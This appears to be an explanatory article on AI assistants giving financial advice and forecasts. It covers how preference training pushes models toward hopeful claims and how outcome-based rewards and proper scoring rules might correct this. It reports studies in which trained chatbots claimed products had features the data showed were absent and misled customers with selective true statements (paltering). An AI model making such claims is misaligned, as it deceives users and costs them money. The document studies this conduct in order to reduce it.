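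These portfolios resemble the specialised ETFs described earlier, which also bought shares after a run of good returns and favourable news. A GPT-5.2 model that recommends index funds to someone asking how to save may still suggest fashionable shares to someone asking how to beat the market. The assistant would be giving a hopeful forecast if it let the user believe that the shares would probably beat the market, but not merely by supplying the list the user asked for. A calibrated answer would include the low success rate of professional fund managers who try to do the same.

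Commercial incentives could make recommendations worse. Tim de Silva, one of Choukhmane's co-authors, told Stanford GSB that developers know many people use their models for financial advice and may have an incentive to promote certain products. An assistant could then have the same kind of conflict of interest as a human adviser, whether or not users liked hopeful forecasts.

### What investors do after asking

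Good advice helps only if people ask for it and follow it. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes 1.7 million queries from ordinary investors on an AI platform. The investors tended to start with broad questions and move on to narrower ones, and they used AI to put companies' information in context. Doing so could help them understand what they own, or give them more reasons to trade individual shares.

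Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, examined what investors did after consulting an AI assistant. She used data from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' trades and holdings to their questions and the assistant's answers. She considered whether the assistant might improve diversification, make people more confident about picking shares, or agree with whatever they already planned and change nothing.

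Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. An assistant that promoted exciting share picks would have shifted investment the other way, and a purely sycophantic one should have had little effect.

The investors also lost less from poor diversification. Baldinger measured this with return loss, the extra return an investor could expect from a diversified portfolio with the same risk. For example, if a handful of shares should earn 6% a year and an equally risky diversified portfolio should earn 8%, the return loss is 2 percentage points. The assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 points, or $430 a year in expected return on a $100,000 portfolio. That is more than half the 0.75-point fee difference between active and index funds in the earlier example. For investors with less diversified portfolios, the reduction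 was 1.01 points.

Users of the assistant may have differed from everyone else to begin with, so a simple comparison of the two groups could have been misleading. Baldinger therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which makes use of differences in when people started using the assistant.

Suppose investors who start using the assistant in March raise the share of their money in index funds from 40% to 50% over the next few months. Investors who haven't started yet go from 42% to 44% over the same period, perhaps because of news about the market. If the March group would also have gained 2 percentage points without the assistant, the assistant's effect is 10 − 2 = 8 points. The researcher makes similar comparisons for people who start in other months and averages the results.

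This removes the effect of lasting differences between investors and of market changes that affect everyone equally, but not the effect of a decision that leads someone both to use the assistant and to change her investments. An investor who has just resolved to simplify her finances may ask the assistant how to do it, then buy an index fund she would have bought anyway. Some of the 7.6 points could come from such decisions. A platform could solve this problem by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers first.

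Results from one platform may also not apply to ChatGPT in general. People who sign up to a wealth-management service probably want help with their whole portfolio, unlike the stock pickers on r/wallstreetbets, where a small chat model's replies leaned bullish. Companies that build assistants on other developers' models usually add their own instructions, and Mezzi's instructions could have encouraged diversification. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and says she has no financial interest in it.

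The assistant may also have been persuasive because it could refer to the investor's own holdings. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, attributes the move into index funds to such personal advice. Gupta notes that finance professors have recommended index funds for decades with limited success. A warning that 60% of someone's savings depends on two technology companies is harder to ignore than general advice to diversify. An assistant that can't see the user's accounts might have less influence.

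An assistant's influence is an advantage only when its advice is good. In the experiment with two index funds, many investors also followed a chatbot that promoted the worse fund.

### Hopeful forecasts about index funds

Baldinger's results are the best evidence so far against the idea that assistants appeal to investors in the same way active funds do. They concern real money, and the assistant moved people towards index funds, the less exciting choice. But she compared index funds with individual shares, so the 7.6-point shift doesn't show whether anyone left an active fund.

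Training on approval could also lead assistants to recommend index funds without making their forecasts accurate. Recommending index funds is standard advice that will appear many times in the models' training text, and the developers' rules quoted earlier encourage it. Raters who know the advice may reward it, and others may not object strongly. But no well-known answer exists for how much an index fund will earn over the next 30 years, so raters have less to guide them and could find a hopeful figure more appealing.

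Such a figure could do a lot of harm even if the user buys a cheap index fund. Suppose a saver wants $1 million in 30 years. If the assistant says the fund should earn 10% a year, she will calculate that she needs to save about $440 a month. If the fund earns only 6%, she will end up with about $440,000, and she would have had to save nearly $1,000 a month to reach her target. Someone auditing her portfolio would find nothing wrong, because she bought a diversified fund with low fees.

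## Training on outcomes instead of first impressions

If raters prefer hopeful answers because they judge them too early, training on later ratings should make the model more accurate. Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop where a chatbot advises customers.

### A shop with hidden features

In each scenario, the shop sells three versions of a product, such as a television. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest version that meets it. Only the chatbot can see the list of features, and the list sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys something or leaves.

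A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops and chose the one with the better service. In the ordinary version, it chose without knowing how its purchase had turned out. In the hindsight version, it first saw simulated results showing whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained chatbots on 10,000 choices of each kind.

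They also measured "true utility". A customer who leaves without buying scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scores 0.77.

With ordinary training, customers' ratings rose while their utility fell. In one set of runs with Llama 2 7B, average utility ended at −0.71 with ordinary training and +0.18 with hindsight training. The negative figure means that customers would have done better, on average, to leave.

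Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, with 100 people for each kind of training. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and then buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
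| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a customer of the ordinary chatbot would give a higher rating than a customer of the honest one about 51% of the time. This supports the earlier prediction that hindsight feedback reduces the bias towards good news, at least for claims about products. It also suggests that an honest adviser need not be unpopular. But in the paper's examples, the honest chatbot could still offer a television that met the customer's requirement. An honest answer about an active fund often contains only bad news, so people may penalise it more in their ratings.

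The chatbots in this trial had learned from an AI judge, so it matters whether people would have made the same choices. In a separate check, the judge preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 20.

### Claims about features the chatbot couldn't see

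*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, shows what ordinary training had changed. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. The study used the same simulated shop but varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. The chatbot's list showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown. The table gives the share of conversations in which a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B said the product had the feature.

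| Chatbot's information | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of a favourable claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unspecified and about 16-fold when it was absent. Forecasting always resembles the unspecified case, because the outcome is not yet known.

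The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same features, and used the probability of each answer to measure what the model believed. After training, the models' claims were much less closely related to these beliefs. Liang and colleagues conclude that a trained model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it. If they are right, its claims were more favourable than its own best estimate, as hopeful forecasts are. The answer to a multiple-choice question is only a rough guide to a model's best estimate, but the change in the claims themselves is large.

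This is stronger evidence against preference training than the comparisons of released models, because the researchers ran that stage themselves and measured favourable claims before and after it. The case is also extreme, because the chatbot had one job, its training rewarded only the customer's approval, and the customer couldn't check what it said. Developers train general assistants on many kinds of request, with several kinds of reward.

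Some of the damage came from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Other things being equal, paltering lowered a customer's utility by about 0.49 before training. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89, more than claims without evidence did. These estimates depend on an AI judge's labels, and people who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

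### From televisions to ten-year forecasts

In the shop, the customer knows the whole outcome as soon as they open the box, but a rater who looks back on a retirement plan after a year has seen very little of what it will do. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If people value each period's results at a fraction γ of the previous period's, a comparison between two advisers made after N periods can be wrong by up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between them. If an investor's γ is 0.95 a year, that limit is 90% after one year and still 57% after ten.

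Simulation avoids the wait, but for a fund the simulated outcome is itself a forecast. If the fund beats its index in 13% of simulations, most simulated clients who believed a 50% forecast will be disappointed, and training will favour the lower figure. If the simulation overstates the fund's chances, the assistant will learn to overstate them too. In the test described earlier, for example, GPT-4o forecast monthly share returns about twice as high as the real ones.

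Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in a rater's expectations, because what the chatbot tells the customer can't influence the simulation. Their results fit this argument, since utility was still positive, at +0.12, when they used the small Llama 2 7B model to simulate outcomes as well. Simulated hindsight therefore removes the reward for exaggerating beyond the best estimate, but it can't correct a best estimate that is too high.

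Raters also need to see what they could have had instead. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. Similarly, a client whose active fund gained 6% a year might be satisfied if nobody mentioned that an index fund had gained 7%.

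The human trial had a related gap, because people who didn't buy anything received no further information. An adviser who talked someone out of a good purchase wouldn't be blamed for it. Training on such feedback could make forecasts too gloomy, so a fair version would also show people what happened to the investments they turned down.

### Rewards that favour the true probability

Once an outcome is known, a developer can score the forecast directly, without a rater. The choice of scoring rule matters because only proper rules, such as the Brier score, give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability.

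Suppose a fund has a 13% chance of beating its index and an assistant states a probability q. If the fund succeeds, the squared error is (1 − q)², and if it fails, the squared error is q². The expected score is

0.13(1 − q)² + 0.87q² = 0.1131 + (q − 0.13)²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 13%, because the last term is then zero. Forecasting 50% raises it from 0.113 to 0.250. Forecasting 0% raises it to 0.130, so the rule penalises excessive pessimism too.

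Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this to questions with known answers. Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They asked the model to state its confidence q as well, and used the reward

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p² points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model still gains by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

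The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, would not work here because its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the squared term, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 on average, or about −0.07. A model could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores exactly 0. The problem disappears when the model can't choose what it is scored on. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses one to train Qwen3-32B on forecasts of real events.

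Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its expected calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. Overconfidence can therefore come from rewarding correct answers as well as from reward models that score confident answers higher. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

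### Training on questions that have resolved

These questions already had answers during the model's training. To train a model on future outcomes, developers need questions that were still open when the model answered them and have since resolved. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, supply thousands of such questions.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated. The model read news headlines from before each forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions.

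| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training helped, though the market remained well ahead. It also showed how easily a technical detail can undermine a proper score. The standard algorithm samples several forecasts for each question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The bolder forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it does worse on average, because 0.9 × 0.01 is less than 0.1 × 0.19. After the division, the 0.01 gain counts as much as the 0.19 loss, so the bolder forecast looks far better because it wins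 90% of the time.

In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, a model trained in the standard way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. A model trained without the division put 7.9% of its forecasts in those ranges, but it sometimes wrote gibberish.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) uses preference training based on actual outcomes. It ranks the two forecasts in each pair by how close they came to the outcome, so a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10% if the event didn't happen. Ranking by closeness alone rewards overconfidence, as in the earlier example of hindsight ratings. Developers who want calibrated forecasts need to record how large each error was, not just which forecast was closer.

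In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained an open Qwen model that searches for its own evidence. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days before each question resolved, and filtered out web pages that revealed the outcome. Calibration error on new questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

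That score is less impressive than the comparison suggests. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and the market's prices scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues had chosen questions on which the market was undecided, and they hid its prices from the models. Their training made the model's probabilities better calibrated, but it didn't make the model good at predicting which events would happen.

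Neither study reports signed error separately for good and bad outcomes, so neither shows whether training made forecasts less hopeful. Training with a proper scoring rule should reduce bias towards either optimism or pessimism, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does for events the user is hoping for.

The method is also hard to extend to distant events. Afifi and colleagues used only questions from after the base model's release, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes from its training text. Testing a ten-year forecast this way would require a ten-year-old model. Developers could instead use old data with the names and dates removed, as Chen and colleagues did with share returns, but a model learns less from anonymous figures than from news about a company.

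### Forecasting contests

AI forecasters now do about as well as very good human ones in contests that score only accuracy. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that people build around language models. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time, so the result was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

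Human professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the organisers of that separate test, reports a result similar to the team comparison. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

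Bots of this kind usually run on commercial models that have been through preference training, which evidently doesn't prevent accurate forecasts when the builder wants accuracy and can measure it. But an ordinary user who asks an assistant whether her restaurant will survive hasn't built a bot for accuracy, and no one will score the answer. The contests therefore don't show that assistants forecast accurately by default.

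### How long a fund's results take to speak

Contest questions resolve within months, and there are many of them. One fund supplies a single yearly return, most of which is luck. Suppose a fund trails its index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, with a tracking error of 5 points. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the yearly gap between the fund and the index. After n years, the average gap has a standard error of 5/√n points. For a 1-point shortfall to stand out by the usual test, it has to be 1.96 times the standard error:

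1 = 1.96 × 5/√n, so n = (1.96 × 5)² ≈ 96 years

Even then, luck would hide the shortfall half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability takes (2.8 × 5)², or 196 years.

This fund would be ahead of its index after ten years about 26% of the time, and a client might then give the adviser who recommended it a glowing rating. Even after ten years, one client's rating of one fund is therefore barely better than a first impression as evidence of whether the advice was good.

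A developer is in a better position than the client because errors average out across funds. Twenty funds followed for ten years give 200 yearly results, about as many as the calculation requires. In practice the developer would need more, because many funds hold the same shares and do well or badly together. But Morningstar's records already cover thousands of funds, so an assistant could learn realistic success rates from them without anyone waiting another ten years, as long as the future resembles the past.

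### Adding accuracy to approval

Developers are unlikely to train a general assistant on accuracy alone, since most requests aren't forecasts and users have to like the product. If they combine a reward for accuracy with a reward for approval, the assistant's behaviour depends on how heavily each is weighted, as it did when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training.

In the earlier worked example, raters chose a 50% forecast over a 13% one 60% of the time, which made the 50% forecast's reward 0.405 higher. Its expected Brier score is only 0.137 worse. If a developer added the approval reward and the Brier-based accuracy reward with equal weight, training would still favour the hopeful forecast. Training would favour the 13% forecast only if approval had about a third of the weight given to accuracy, or less.

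Small exaggerations are harder to remove. Suppose approval rises steadily with the forecast, by 0.405 over those 37 points, and counts a tenth as much as accuracy. The assistant then gets the highest total reward by forecasting about 18%. As with Brunnermeier and Parker's investors, a small error does less harm than good.

Training a model to state more accurate numbers may also do little to correct the words around them, or vice versa. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the confidence a model expresses in words is not a reliable guide to the probabilities it computes internally, and that the tone of a prompt can raise this expressed confidence without making it more informative. Numbers can also be less reliable than words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing questions it should have been unsure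 about wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale.

The Brier score would also miss the problem raised earlier, where an assistant says 13% and then praises the manager at length. To score the prose too, a developer could remove the number, ask readers what chance of success the reply suggests, and apply the Brier score to their estimates. If readers thought the fund had an even chance, the assistant would receive the same penalty as if it had said 50%.
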